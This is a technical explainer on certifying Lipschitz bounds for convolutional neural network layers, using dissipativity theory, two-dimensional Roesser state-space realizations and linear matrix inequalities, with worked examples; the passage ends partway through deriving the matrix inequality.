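# Certifying convolutional layers with dissipativity and linear matrix inequalities

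## What is being certified, and what does a reader need to know first?

A convolutional neural network passes a grid of numbers, most often an image, through a chain of layers to produce an output such as a list of scores, one per class. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Engineers use these networks for image recognition, audio processing and medical data, but the outputs can be fragile. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that trained networks have inputs at which a very small change, measured as Euclidean distance, produces a large change in the last layer's output. The paper calls these inputs adversarial examples.

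One response is to prove that, for some number γ, the output never moves more than γ times as far as the input does. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems respond to their inputs, offers a way to compute γ. The method treats a convolutional layer as a system that stores and releases an abstract kind of energy, and uses convex optimization to check that the energy coming out never exceeds a fixed multiple of the energy going in.

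### The Lipschitz constant

Let f be the function that a network computes. The Lipschitz constant of f, in the definition that Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use, is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

The double bars stand for the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Any number larger than L also satisfies the inequality, and a Lipschitz bound, written γ, is a number proved to be at least as large as L. If γ = 3, changing an image by 0.1 changes the scores by at most 0.3. For a classifier, the bound can be used to derive a certified radius, a size of input change below which the predicted class provably stays the same. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that when a network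 controls a machine, its Lipschitz constant also limits the controller's gain, and engineers need that limit to prove the whole control loop stable.

The Lipschitz constant of a single layer Mu + b, with a weight matrix M and a constant vector b, is easy to compute. It is the largest singular value of M (its spectral norm), which is the greatest factor by which M can stretch a vector. For a whole network, Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even with only two weight matrices and the simplest common nonlinearity between them. They showed that the two matrices can be chosen so that computing the constant also solves a problem already known to be NP-hard, minimizing a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the exact constant of every such network in polynomial time, so practical methods compute upper bounds instead.

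The easiest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It is valid because each layer stretches a difference by at most its own norm, and the usual nonlinearities do not stretch differences. The bound is often loose because it is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most is carried through the nonlinearity to the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in practice these directions tend not to be aligned. Scaman and Virmaux analyzed an idealized case, with random directions and one dominant singular value in each layer, where the product bound exceeds their own refined bound by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five linear layers. They present this as the best improvement one could hope for, and the improvement will usually be smaller in real networks.

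*Intriguing properties of neural networks* pointed out that a small bound guarantees no small change to the input has a large effect, but a large bound does not prove that such a change exists. A loose bound can therefore make a robust network look fragile, but not the reverse.

### Convolutional layers and activation functions

The simplest convolutional layer acts on a signal with one axis, such as a sound recording. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, write it in a form equivalent to

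y[i] = b + K[0] u[i] + K[1] u[i − 1] + … + K[r] u[i − r].

Here u[i] is the input at position i, a vector with one entry per channel (one for a mono recording, two for stereo). The matrices K[0] to K[r] make up the kernel, and each has one column per input channel and one row per output channel. The vector b is the bias. When i − t falls before the start of the signal, u[i − t] is set to zero, which is called zero padding.

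An image has two axes, so the kernel has two indices:

y[i₁, i₂] = b + Σ K[t₁, t₂] u[i₁ − t₁, i₂ − t₂],

where the sum runs over t₁ from 0 to r₁ and t₂ from 0 to r₂. A colour image has three channels. A layer with a 3-by-3 kernel that turns those three channels into sixteen has nine matrices of size 16 by 3, or 432 weights, and this number does not depend on the size of the picture. Machine-learning texts often centre the kernel on the current pixel, so that the sum also reaches pixels ahead of it. Renumbering the positions brings such a kernel into the form above, as Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, explain.

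For a fixed image size, one can also write the same layer as a single large matrix, called its Toeplitz matrix, acting on the list of all pixel values. For a 32-by-32 colour image and sixteen output channels of the same size, this matrix has 16,384 rows and 3,072 columns. Nearly all of its roughly 50 million entries are zeros or copies of the same 432 weights. The matrix also grows with the image. Gramlich and colleagues avoid it by treating an image as a signal on an unbounded grid, with zeros everywhere outside the picture, so one value of γ holds for images of every size.

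Between convolutional layers stands an activation function, a fixed scalar function σ that acts on each entry separately. The most common is the ReLU, σ(a) = max(0, a). Without activation functions the whole network would collapse into one linear filter plus a constant. For the ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, a line through any two points of the graph has a slope between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ (σ(a) − σ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1 for all a ≠ b.

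The upper limit ensures that these functions never enlarge a difference. The lower limit also provides information, but the product of spectral norms does not use it.

A small layer illustrates the theory. Its input has one axis and one channel, its kernel is K[0] = 1 and K[1] = −1, and it has no bias. The output is y[i] = u[i] − u[i − 1], the change from one position to the next. A constant input gives zeros after the first position. The alternating input 1, −1, 1, −1, … gives outputs of size 2 after the first position, so the ratio of the output norm to the input norm approaches 2 as the signal gets longer. No input gives a ratio above 2, so the Lipschitz constant over signals of all lengths is 2.

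### Dissipativity in one time variable

Dissipativity is a form of energy bookkeeping. Consider a system that moves forward in steps k = 0, 1, 2, … and has an input u[k], an output y[k] and a state x[k], the state being whatever the system carries over from the past. A supply rate s(u, y) is a function that gives the amount of energy entering at a step. A storage function S(x) gives the energy held in the state and is never negative. The system is dissipative with respect to s if some storage function satisfies the dissipation inequality

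S(x[k + 1]) ≤ S(x[k]) + s(u[k], y[k])

at every step, for every input and every starting state. Stored energy can leak away, but it cannot grow by more than the supply. Van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, gives the same definition in continuous time, with an integral of the supply rate over a time interval.

*Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007) illustrates the definition with an electrical circuit. The supply rate is voltage times current, the storage is the energy in the capacitor and the inductor, and the difference between the two sides of the inequality is the heat lost in the resistors. A neural network has no physical flow to account for, so the analyst is free to choose the supply rate, and that choice determines which property the inequality proves.

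To limit the gain, choose s(u, y) = γ²|u|² − |y|², where the single bars denote the norm of the vector at one step. Add up the dissipation inequality over the steps 0 to N − 1. The intermediate storage terms cancel, which leaves

S(x[N]) − S(x[0]) ≤ γ² Σ |u[k]|² − Σ |y[k]|².

Suppose the system starts at rest with no stored energy, so S(x[0]) = 0. Since S(x[N]) cannot be negative, the right-hand side cannot be negative. Hence Σ |y[k]|² ≤ γ² Σ |u[k]|², and taking square roots gives ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖. Van der Schaft proves the continuous version by the same short argument, with a factor of ½ in the supply rate that does not affect the result.

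This limits the size of the output, whereas a Lipschitz bound has to limit the difference between two outputs. To get such a bound, we run two inputs through the system and apply the same argument to the differences in input, state and output. Control theorists call this version incremental. For a convolution on its own, it adds no requirement, because the bias cancels in the subtraction and the differences pass through the same kernel. Activation functions are not linear, so for them the incremental version is a separate requirement.

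### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

Someone still has to find a storage function. In the difference filter, the state is simply the previous input, x[k] = u[k − 1], and the output is y[k] = u[k] − x[k]. Try the storage function S(x) = p x² with an unknown number p ≥ 0, and write g for γ². At each step the new state is the current input, so the dissipation inequality reads

p u² ≤ p x² + g u² − (u − x)².

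Collecting all terms on one side gives (p − 1)x² + 2xu + (g − 1 − p)u² ≥ 0, and this has to hold for all numbers x and u. That is the same as requiring that the symmetric matrix

```
[ p − 1        1      ]
[   1      g − 1 − p  ]
```

have no negative eigenvalue. Mathematicians call such a matrix positive semidefinite. Its entries depend on the unknowns p and g only through sums and constant multiples, so the requirement is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, define the general case in the same way: an affine combination of symmetric matrices has to be positive semidefinite. The values that satisfy an LMI always form a convex set, which is why computers can search it efficiently and without getting stuck in a merely local optimum.

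A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. In the example, it minimizes g. A 2-by-2 symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are nonnegative, so the conditions are p ≥ 1, g ≥ 1 + p and (p − 1)(g − 1 − p) ≥ 1. Two nonnegative numbers whose product is at least 1 have a sum of at least 2. The diagonal entries sum to g − 2, so g must be at least 4, and p = 2 attains this value. The optimal value g = 4 gives γ = 2, the true Lipschitz constant. At this optimum, the energy lost in each step is (x + u)², which is zero when each input is the negative of the one before it, as in the alternating signal found earlier by hand to be the worst case.

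It was safe to guess that S is quadratic. Willems reports that a linear system in one time variable with a quadratic supply rate has a quadratic storage function whenever it has any storage function. With several channels and a longer kernel, p becomes a matrix, and a numerical solver searches for it.

### Where the method came from

Jan Willems, a control theorist, made dissipativity a subject of its own in a two-part article published in 1972 (van der Schaft, *Introduction to Jan C. Willems' 'Dissipative Dynamical Systems, Part I'*, 2022). He built on work by Brockett, Kalman, Yakubovich and Popov, and regarded the storage function as an extension of the Lyapunov function, a tool from 1892 for proving that a system without inputs is stable. The search for quadratic storage functions also brought linear matrix inequalities, and the acronym LMI, into control theory. Separately, in 1975 Roesser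 extended the state-space model, which describes a system by a state and its update rule, from one time axis to the two axes of an image. Ahn, Shi and Basin (2015) combined dissipativity with Roesser's model well before anyone applied the pair to neural networks. Their paper, *Two-Dimensional Dissipative Control and Filtering for Roesser Model*, derives a sufficient condition for such a system to be dissipative and uses it to design controllers and filters.

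Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP for neural networks in 2019. It replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities and solves an SDP to compute a Lipschitz bound for a fully connected network, in which every entry of a layer's output depends on every entry of its input. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that counterexamples exist to the version that couples different neurons, and uses a diagonal version that avoids them. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied dissipativity layer by layer. Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, then derived one LMI per layer, but still wrote each convolution as a large matrix whose size depends on the image. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer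 (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, removed that dependence for signals with one axis by giving the convolution a state, as in the difference filter above. Gramlich and colleagues did the same for images in 2023 with Roesser's model, and in 2024 Pauli and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer analysis to most of the other layer types in common use. *LipKernel* (2024) used this analysis to construct convolutional layers that satisfy the LMIs by design, and *LipSSM* (2026) builds on that work for networks made of state-space layers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) counts SDPs among the leading efficient methods both for verifying Lipschitz bounds and for training networks under them.

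## How does a convolution become a dynamical system?

A dissipation inequality requires a state, which the usual description of a convolutional layer lacks. Machine-learning software describes the layer by its kernel, which control theory calls an impulse response, meaning the output produced by a single nonzero input. The matrix inequalities use the matrices A, B, C and D of a state-space model, so the kernel must first be converted into one. For the difference filter, the previous input served as the state. The same approach works for longer kernels on one axis, but images are harder because each pixel has predecessors in two directions.

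### One axis

Take the one-axis convolution y[i] = b + K[0] u[i] + … + K[r] u[i − r]. Write c for its number of output channels and c₋ for its number of input channels, where the minus sign refers to the layer before. Computing y[i] takes the current input and the r inputs before it. Stack those earlier inputs into a state, oldest first:

x[i] = (u[i − r], …, u[i − 2], u[i − 1]).

One step later the oldest entry drops out, the others move up one place, and the current input fills the gap at the end. In their work on one-axis networks, Pauli and colleagues write this as x[i + 1] = A x[i] + B u[i] and y[i] = b + C x[i] + D u[i], with

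```
A = [ 0  I ]    B = [ 0 ]    C = [ K[r]  …  K[1] ]    D = K[0]
    [ 0  0 ]        [ I ]
```

Here I is an identity matrix. A and B contain no weights and only shift entries, while C and D hold the whole kernel. The state has r·c₋ entries. It starts at zero, which reproduces the zero padding. The four matrices don't depend on the signal's length, so they are the same for a one-second recording and a one-hour recording.

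A centred kernel uses inputs that have not arrived yet, so its output has to be delayed. For example, the smoothing filter y[i] = (u[i − 1] + u[i] + u[i + 1])/3 needs u[i + 1] at position i, and no state can contain it. Delaying the output by one position, so that y′[i] = y[i − 1], gives y′[i] = (u[i − 2] + u[i − 1] + u[i])/3, which uses only present and past inputs and has r = 2. In general, a kernel K with indices from −ℓ to ℓ becomes K′[t] = K[t − ℓ] with t running from 0 to 2ℓ, and the output arrives ℓ positions late. The delay moves the output entries without altering them, so every norm and the Lipschitz constant stay the same.

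A second kind of state stores unfinished outputs instead of old inputs. For r = 2 it has two parts, p and q:

p[i + 1] = K[2] u[i]
q[i + 1] = p[i] + K[1] u[i]
y[i] = b + q[i] + K[0] u[i].

The system multiplies each input by its weights as soon as it arrives, and the state stores the partial sums until the remaining terms arrive. This state has r·c entries instead of r·c₋, so it is smaller when a layer has fewer output channels than input channels. The construction for images uses both kinds of state, one along each axis.

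### Two states for two axes

Let i₁ count the rows from the top and i₂ the columns from the left. In the model that Roesser introduced in *A discrete state-space model for linear image processing* (1975), every pixel has two states. The first, x₁, travels down the image, and the second, x₂, travels to the right:

x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂] = A₁₁ x₁[i₁, i₂] + A₁₂ x₂[i₁, i₂] + B₁ u[i₁, i₂]
x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1] = A₂₁ x₁[i₁, i₂] + A₂₂ x₂[i₁, i₂] + B₂ u[i₁, i₂]
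y[i₁, i₂] = g + C₁ x₁[i₁, i₂] + C₂ x₂[i₁, i₂] + D u[i₁, i₂].

Gramlich and colleagues added the constant g to account for the bias. At the edges of the image, the states are zero, with x₁[0, i₂] = 0 for every column and x₂[i₁, 0] = 0 for every row. This again amounts to zero padding.

Given these edge values, one can compute all states and outputs in any order that reaches each pixel after its upper and left neighbours, such as row by row. At each pixel, the state x₁ can depend only on inputs in rows above, in the same column or further left, and x₂ only on inputs in columns to the left, in the same row or above. Together with the current input, these inputs cover the whole rectangle extending up and left from the pixel. By convention the computation starts in the upper left corner, but it could start in any other.

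With one axis, the state contains everything about the past that is needed to compute the future. In an image, the pair (x₁, x₂) at one pixel contains only part of that information. *New Results in 2-D Systems Theory, 2-D State-Space Models* (Levy, Kung and Morf, 1976) distinguishes this local state from the global state, which preserves all the past information. A program that works row by row has to store x₁ for every column to compute the next row, so its memory use grows with the width of the image. The local state stays the same size, and the sizes of the matrices A, B, C and D depend on it rather than on the global state.

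Roesser's is not the only state-space model for images. The main alternative bears the names of Fornasini and Marchesini. In its usual form it has a single state per pixel, which depends on the states and inputs of the upper and left neighbours:

x[i₁ + 1, i₂ + 1] = F₁ x[i₁, i₂ + 1] + F₂ x[i₁ + 1, i₂] + G₁ u[i₁, i₂ + 1] + G₂ u[i₁ + 1, i₂].

Stacking x₁ and x₂ into one vector turns any Roesser model into this form. Fornasini and Marchesini (1978) considered their model the most general one available. In 1976, Levy and colleagues had preferred Roesser's model, arguing that it can accommodate the others. Gramlich and colleagues treat the two as equally expressive, and most work on neural networks uses Roesser's.

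### The matrices for an image kernel

Gramlich and colleagues proved that every convolutional layer on images has a Roesser model, and generated the matrices with a software toolbox that manipulates symbolic expressions. That was too slow for large layers. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, replaced the toolbox with a formula that copies the kernel straight into the matrices. Pauli and colleagues then built their layer-by-layer analysis of general architectures on the same formula. Four of the blocks together contain the kernel in reverse order:

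```
[ A₁₂ | B₁ ]     [ K[r₁,r₂]  …  K[r₁,1] | K[r₁,0] ]
[     |    ]  =  [    ⋮            ⋮    |    ⋮    ]
[     |    ]     [ K[1,r₂]   …  K[1,1]  | K[1,0]  ]
[-----+----]     [----------------------+---------]
[ C₂  | D  ]     [ K[0,r₂]   …  K[0,1]  | K[0,0]  ]
```

The other blocks are fixed patterns of zeros and identity matrices:

```
A₁₁ = [ 0  0 ]    C₁ = [ 0  I ]    A₂₂ = [ 0  I ]    B₂ = [ 0 ]
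      [ I  0 ]                           [ 0  0 ]         [ I ]

A₂₁ = 0           g = b
```

For a 3-by-3 kernel, r₁ = r₂ = 2 and each state has two parts. Call the parts of x₂ v and w. The blocks A₂₂ and B₂ are the shift from the one-axis case, so v = u[i₁, i₂ − 2] and w = u[i₁, i₂ − 1] are simply the last two pixels of the current row. Call the parts of x₁ p and q. Their updates are

p[i₁ + 1, i₂] = K[2,2] v + K[2,1] w + K[2,0] u
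q[i₁ + 1, i₂] = p + K[1,2] v + K[1,1] w + K[1,0] u
y[i₁, i₂] = b + q + K[0,2] v + K[0,1] w + K[0,0] u,

with everything on the right taken at pixel [i₁, i₂]. Each line applies one row of the kernel to the three most recent pixels of the current image row. The first result moves down one row as p, picks up the second kernel row there and becomes q, then moves down again and becomes part of an output. Along the rows the model stores pixels, and down the columns it stores unfinished outputs. The state x₁ therefore has c·r₁ entries and x₂ has c₋·r₂.

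The formula is correct for kernels of any size, as we can see by tracing each route from input to output. The direct route through D multiplies the input by K[0,0]. An input that moves t₂ columns through x₂ and leaves through C₂ is multiplied by K[0,t₂]. One that enters x₁ directly through B₁ and moves down t₁ rows is multiplied by K[t₁,0]. Inputs that pass through x₂ first and then enter x₁ through A₁₂ are multiplied by the remaining entries, K[t₁,t₂] with both indices positive. There are no other routes, because A₂₁ = 0 means that x₁ does not feed back into x₂. Pauli and colleagues prove the result with the same decomposition, written as an identity between transfer functions in two variables, whose exponents give the delays along the two axes.

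### A 2-by-2 example

The smallest interesting case is a 2-by-2 kernel with one input channel, one output channel, no bias and all four weights equal to 1. Each output is the sum of a pixel, its left neighbour, its upper neighbour and the pixel diagonally between them. Here r₁ = r₂ = 1, so the shift blocks A₁₁ and A₂₂ shrink to a single zero, and the formula gives

x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂] = x₂[i₁, i₂] + u[i₁, i₂]
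x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1] = u[i₁, i₂]
y[i₁, i₂] = x₁[i₁, i₂] + x₂[i₁, i₂] + u[i₁, i₂].

Run these equations on an image with 1 and 2 in its upper row and 3 and 4 in its lower row. The states continue past the edge of the picture until they are empty, so nine positions have a nonzero output:

| Position [i₁, i₂] | u | x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁ + x₂ + u | Direct convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
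| [0, 1] | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 |
| [0, 2] | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 0] | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 + 1 |
| [1, 1] | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 |
| [1, 2] | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 + 2 |
| [2, 0] | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| [2, 1] | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 + 3 |
| [2, 2] | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns are equal at every position. At position [1, 1], for example, x₂ = 3 is the left neighbour and x₁ = 3 is the sum 1 + 2 passed down from the row above.

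The output is a 3-by-3 image, larger than the input. Practitioners call this full padding. Most networks use same padding, which keeps the output as large as the input, or no padding, which shrinks it. Both keep only part of the full output. In this example, same padding keeps the four outputs at the positions of the original pixels, which are 1, 3, 4 and 10, and no padding keeps only the 10. The norm of a part is never larger than the norm of the whole, so a Lipschitz bound for the full output also holds for same padding and no padding.

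### How much smaller the description is

Without a state, the same layer on the same 2-by-2 image is a Toeplitz matrix. List the pixels row by row and keep the four outputs at the original positions:

```
[ y[0,0] ]   [ 1  0  0  0 ] [ u[0,0] ]
[ y[0,1] ] = [ 1  1  0  0 ] [ u[0,1] ]
[ y[1,0] ]   [ 1  0  1  0 ] [ u[1,0] ]
[ y[1,1] ]   [ 1  1  1  1 ] [ u[1,1] ]
```

This matrix is manageable for such a small image, but it grows quickly. For example, suppose a 3-by-3 kernel with same padding turns 16 channels into 32 on a 14-by-14 image. The input has 14 · 14 · 16 = 3,136 entries and the output has 14 · 14 · 32 = 6,272, so the Toeplitz matrix is 6,272 by 3,136 and has almost 20 million entries. Doubling the height and width of the image multiplies the number of entries by 16.

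In the Roesser model of this layer, x₁ has 2 · 32 = 64 entries and x₂ has 2 · 16 = 32. Together, A, B, C and D form a 128-by-112 matrix with about 14,000 entries. The matrix has the same dimensions for any image size.

A Roesser model need not be this compact. Gramlich and colleagues describe one that needs no cleverness at all: let x₁ and x₂ each store every earlier pixel that the kernel can reach from their own direction. For a square kernel with r₁ = r₂ = r, each state then has c₋·r(r + 1) entries. Pixels that lie both above and to the left of the current one appear in both states, so the two can never take arbitrary values independently. The sizes compare as follows:

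| Layer | Explicit formula, x₁ + x₂ | Every needed pixel, x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 kernel, 1 → 1 channel | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 5-by-5 kernel, 5 → 5 channels | 20 + 20 = 40 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| 3-by-3 kernel, 16 → 32 channels | 64 + 32 = 96 | 96 + 96 = 192 |
| 3-by-3 kernel, 3 → 16 channels | 32 + 6 = 38 | 18 + 18 = 36 |

The solver has to find a symmetric matrix for each state, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the state size. For the layer with 16 and 32 channels, these matrices have 2,608 unknowns with the explicit formula and 9,312 with the redundant model. A redundant model can still be useful, since different realizations of the same kernel can lead to different Lipschitz bounds. The last row of the table shows the kind of layer that often comes first in a network for colour images. The explicit formula saves nothing there, because it stores unfinished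 outputs in 16 channels, while the image has only three.

### Stride, dilation and more than two axes

Many layers skip positions to shrink the image. A layer with stride 2 on one axis and three kernel matrices computes

y[i] = b + K[0] u[2i] + K[1] u[2i − 1] + K[2] u[2i − 2].

Moving the input by one position no longer moves the output by a whole number of positions, so the state equations above do not apply directly. Grouping the inputs in pairs restores the pattern. With ũ[i] = (u[2i − 1], u[2i]), the layer becomes

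y[i] = b + [K[1] K[0]] ũ[i] + [0 K[2]] ũ[i − 1],

an ordinary convolution with stride 1, half as many positions and twice as many input channels. Grouping only rearranges the numbers in the signal and leaves its norm unchanged, so a Lipschitz bound for the regrouped layer is also one for the original.

For images, a stride of 2 along both axes requires grouping the pixels into 2-by-2 blocks, each treated as one position with 4c₋ channels. With a 3-by-3 kernel, x₂ holds two pixels from the previous block, and x₁ holds one row of unfinished outputs. For 16 input and 32 output channels, each state has 32 entries. The strided layer has a smaller state than the stride-1 layer, but its input vector at each position has 64 entries instead of 16.

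Dilation puts gaps between a kernel's entries so that it covers a larger area with the same number of weights. With one gap between neighbouring entries, a 3-by-3 kernel covers a 5-by-5 area. Pauli and colleagues fill the gaps with zero matrices and treat the result as an ordinary 5-by-5 kernel, which doubles r₁ and r₂ and therefore the size of both states. There is a shortcut if only the single layer's Lipschitz constant is needed. With one gap, each output uses only pixels whose row and column numbers differ from its own by even amounts. The layer therefore splits the image into four interleaved smaller images and applies the undilated kernel to each separately. Over images of all sizes, its Lipschitz constant equals that of the undilated layer.

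For data with three or more axes, such as videos and medical scans, the Roesser model has one state per axis. Pauli and colleagues keep unfinished outputs along the first axis and store pixels along all the others. For a 2-by-2-by-2 kernel, the state x₃ holds the previous pixel on the current line (size c₋), x₂ holds two pixels from the previous line (size 2c₋), and x₁ holds the contribution of the previous slice to the coming outputs (size c). Each further axis multiplies the number of stored pixels. For example, a 3-by-3-by-3 kernel from 16 to 32 channels needs 64 entries in x₁, 96 in x₂ and 32 in x₃.

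### How few states are enough

A realization is minimal if no other realization of the same convolution has fewer state entries. For systems on one axis, the theory has been complete since the 1960s. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) gives Kalman's central theorem that a realization is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable. It is controllable if suitable inputs can steer the state to any value, and observable if the initial state can be determined from the inputs and outputs. Both properties are simple rank conditions on matrices. Any two minimal realizations of the same convolution differ only by a change of coordinates in the state.

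The one-axis model that stores old inputs is always controllable, because the inputs fill the state directly. It is observable if the last kernel matrix K[r] has full column rank, meaning that K[r] sends no nonzero vector to zero. This rank condition requires at least as many output channels as input channels, since K[r] would otherwise have more columns than rows. Most kernels satisfy it when the layer has enough output channels.

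For images, Pauli and colleagues prove that their explicit realization is minimal if the numbers of input and output channels are equal and the corner matrix K[r₁, r₂] has full rank. Almost every square matrix has full rank, so the second condition rarely fails in practice. The proof collapses the two axes into one. If both states of any Roesser model of the kernel advance along the same time axis, the result is a one-axis system with the same total number of state entries. Its kernel matrices are sums along the diagonals of the original kernel, on which t₁ + t₂ is constant. The last diagonal contains only K[r₁, r₂], which acts on the input from r₁ + r₂ steps ago. By the one-axis theory, a full-rank matrix at that delay needs at least c·(r₁ + r₂) state entries, which is the number the explicit realization has. For example, the all-ones kernel collapses to the weights 1, 2, 1, which need two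 states, and the model above has two.

When the numbers of input and output channels differ, the same argument still gives a lower limit, but the explicit realization can exceed it. The layer from 16 to 32 channels needs at least 16 · 4 = 64 entries if the corner matrix has full rank, and the formula uses 96. For the layer from 3 to 16 channels, the formula is certainly not minimal, because it uses 38 entries and the redundant model uses 36. Storing each of the eight other pixels in the kernel's window only once reduces this to 24, while the lower limit is 12. Pauli and colleagues name minimal realizations for all channel sizes as the next step.

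Gramlich and colleagues point out that finding a minimal realization is an unsolved problem for two-axis systems in general, not just for neural networks. Such systems have several competing notions of controllability, and none of them can be combined with observability to test for minimality, as Kalman's can. Coordinate changes are also more restricted. One can transform x₁ and x₂ separately, but mixing them would destroy the separation between what travels down and what travels right.

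The number of states a model needs can depend on whether its entries are real or complex. Levy and colleagues showed this with the transfer function (z + w)/(zw − 1), where z and w stand for one step forward along each axis. It has degree one in each variable, which suggests one state per axis. But matching the coefficients of such a model requires t² = −1, where t is a combination of the model's entries. This equation has no real solution, so a model with real entries needs a third state. Before this became clear, researchers could hope that the degree always gives the minimal number of states. Fornasini and Marchesini objected that the theory built on that hope relied on a conjecture drawn from low-order examples.

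This problem is less severe for convolutional layers. The example of Levy and colleagues has a denominator, so it feeds earlier outputs back into later ones, whereas a convolution only adds up a finite number of weighted inputs. Varoufakis, Paraskevopoulos and Antoniou (1987) had already found a minimal Roesser model for such filters with one input and one output channel, which one can read off a block diagram. The explicit formula for convolutional layers extends that model to several channels. A certificate does not require a minimal model, because a Roesser model with extra states describes the same layer and only makes the solver take longer.

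## How does a matrix inequality prove the bound for one layer?

The argument for the difference filter also works for any one-dimensional kernel. Once we find a storage function that satisfies the dissipation inequality, summing the inequality over all positions gives the gain bound. On an image, energy leaves each pixel in two directions, so the proof needs a second storage function.

### Energy on a grid

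Recall that x₁ is the state that travels down the image and x₂ the state that travels to the right. Give each its own storage function, S₁(x₁) and S₂(x₂), neither of which is ever negative. The dissipation inequality that Gramlich and colleagues use for images has to hold at every pixel:

S₁(x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂]) + S₂(x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1]) ≤ S₁(x₁[i₁, i₂]) + S₂(x₂[i₁, i₂]) + s(u[i₁, i₂], y[i₁, i₂]).

The right side of the inequality is the energy that arrives from above and from the left, plus the supply at the pixel itself. The left side is the energy that leaves downwards and to the right. Energy can be lost at a pixel but not created there. Energy that arrives from the left can also leave downwards.

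Because of this exchange, one cannot treat the rows and columns as two separate systems, each with its own inequality. Yan, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Two-Dimensional Feedback Systems over Networks Using Dissipativity*, make this point for two-axis systems in general and put the sum S₁ + S₂ into a single inequality. They call this form of storage relatively conservative, since no term mixes x₁ with x₂, but use it because it simplifies the analysis. It also makes the storage easier to track, because the two states go to different neighbours and a mixed term could not be assigned to either one.

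### Adding up the pixels

Take a rectangle of N₁ rows and N₂ columns that starts in the upper left corner, and add up the inequality over all its pixels. Look at a single column first. The term S₁(x₁[1, i₂]) appears on the left-hand side at row 0, as energy leaving downwards, and on the right-hand side at row 1, as energy arriving from above. It cancels. The same happens at every boundary between two rows, so only the first and last terms of the column remain. Along each row, the S₂ terms cancel in the same way. What is left is

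Σ S₁(x₁[N₁, i₂]) + Σ S₂(x₂[i₁, N₂]) ≤ Σ S₁(x₁[0, i₂]) + Σ S₂(x₂[i₁, 0]) + ΣΣ s(u[i₁, i₂], y[i₁, i₂]).

The single sums run along the edges of the rectangle, and the double sum runs over its pixels. The inequality means that the energy leaving through the bottom and right edges is at most the energy entering through the top and left edges plus the total supply.

The states along the top and left edges are zero, so no energy enters there. The energy that leaves cannot be negative. The total supply is therefore at least zero:

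ΣΣ s(u[i₁, i₂], y[i₁, i₂]) ≥ 0.

With the supply rate s(u, y) = γ²|u|² − |y|², we get Σ |y|² ≤ γ² Σ |u|², where both sums are over the rectangle. Enlarging the rectangle until it contains every nonzero output gives ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖.

Checking the inequality at every pixel is no stricter than checking its sum over every rectangle, because a rectangle can be a single pixel. Gramlich and colleagues conclude that the two conditions are equivalent, provided that both must hold for arbitrary states along the edges. When the edge states are not zero, the gain inequality has an extra constant, which Yan and colleagues show is the energy stored along the top and left edges.

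### Why the bias drops out

Applying this gain bound to the differences Δu, Δx₁, Δx₂ and Δy between two runs of the layer gives the Lipschitz bound ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖. The gain bound applies to these differences because they obey the Roesser equations without a constant term, since the bias cancels, and because their edge states are also zero.

On an unbounded grid, we must work with differences. Far from the picture, a layer with bias b outputs b at every position, so its output has an infinite norm. The difference of two outputs is zero there and has a finite norm.

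### The linear matrix inequality

To turn the pixel inequality into something a computer can check, choose quadratic storage functions, S₁(x₁) = x₁ᵀP₁x₁ and S₂(x₂) = x₂ᵀP₂x₂, where P₁ and P₂ are unknown symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Since the differences obey the same linear equations as the signals themselves, the Δ can be left out from here on. Write x₁⁺ for the state passed to the pixel below and x₂⁺ for the state passed to the pixel on the right. The energy lost at a pixel, which is the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side, is then

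x₁ᵀP₁x₁ + x₂ᵀP₂x₂ + γ²uᵀu − x₁⁺ᵀP₁x₁⁺ − x₂⁺ᵀP₂x₂⁺ − yᵀy.

Stack x₁, x₂ and u into one vector v. The state equations say that multiplying v by the matrix made of A, B, C and D gives the stacked vector of x₁⁺, x₂⁺ and y. The lost energy therefore has the form vᵀMv, a quadratic function of v alone. It is nonnegative for every v exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue:

```
      [ P   0  ]     [ A  B ]ᵀ [ P  0 ] [ A  B ]
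M  =  [ 0  γ²I ]  −  [ C  D ]  [ 0  I ] [ C  D ]   ⪰  0,

      [ P₁  0  ]
P  =  [ 0   P₂ ]
```

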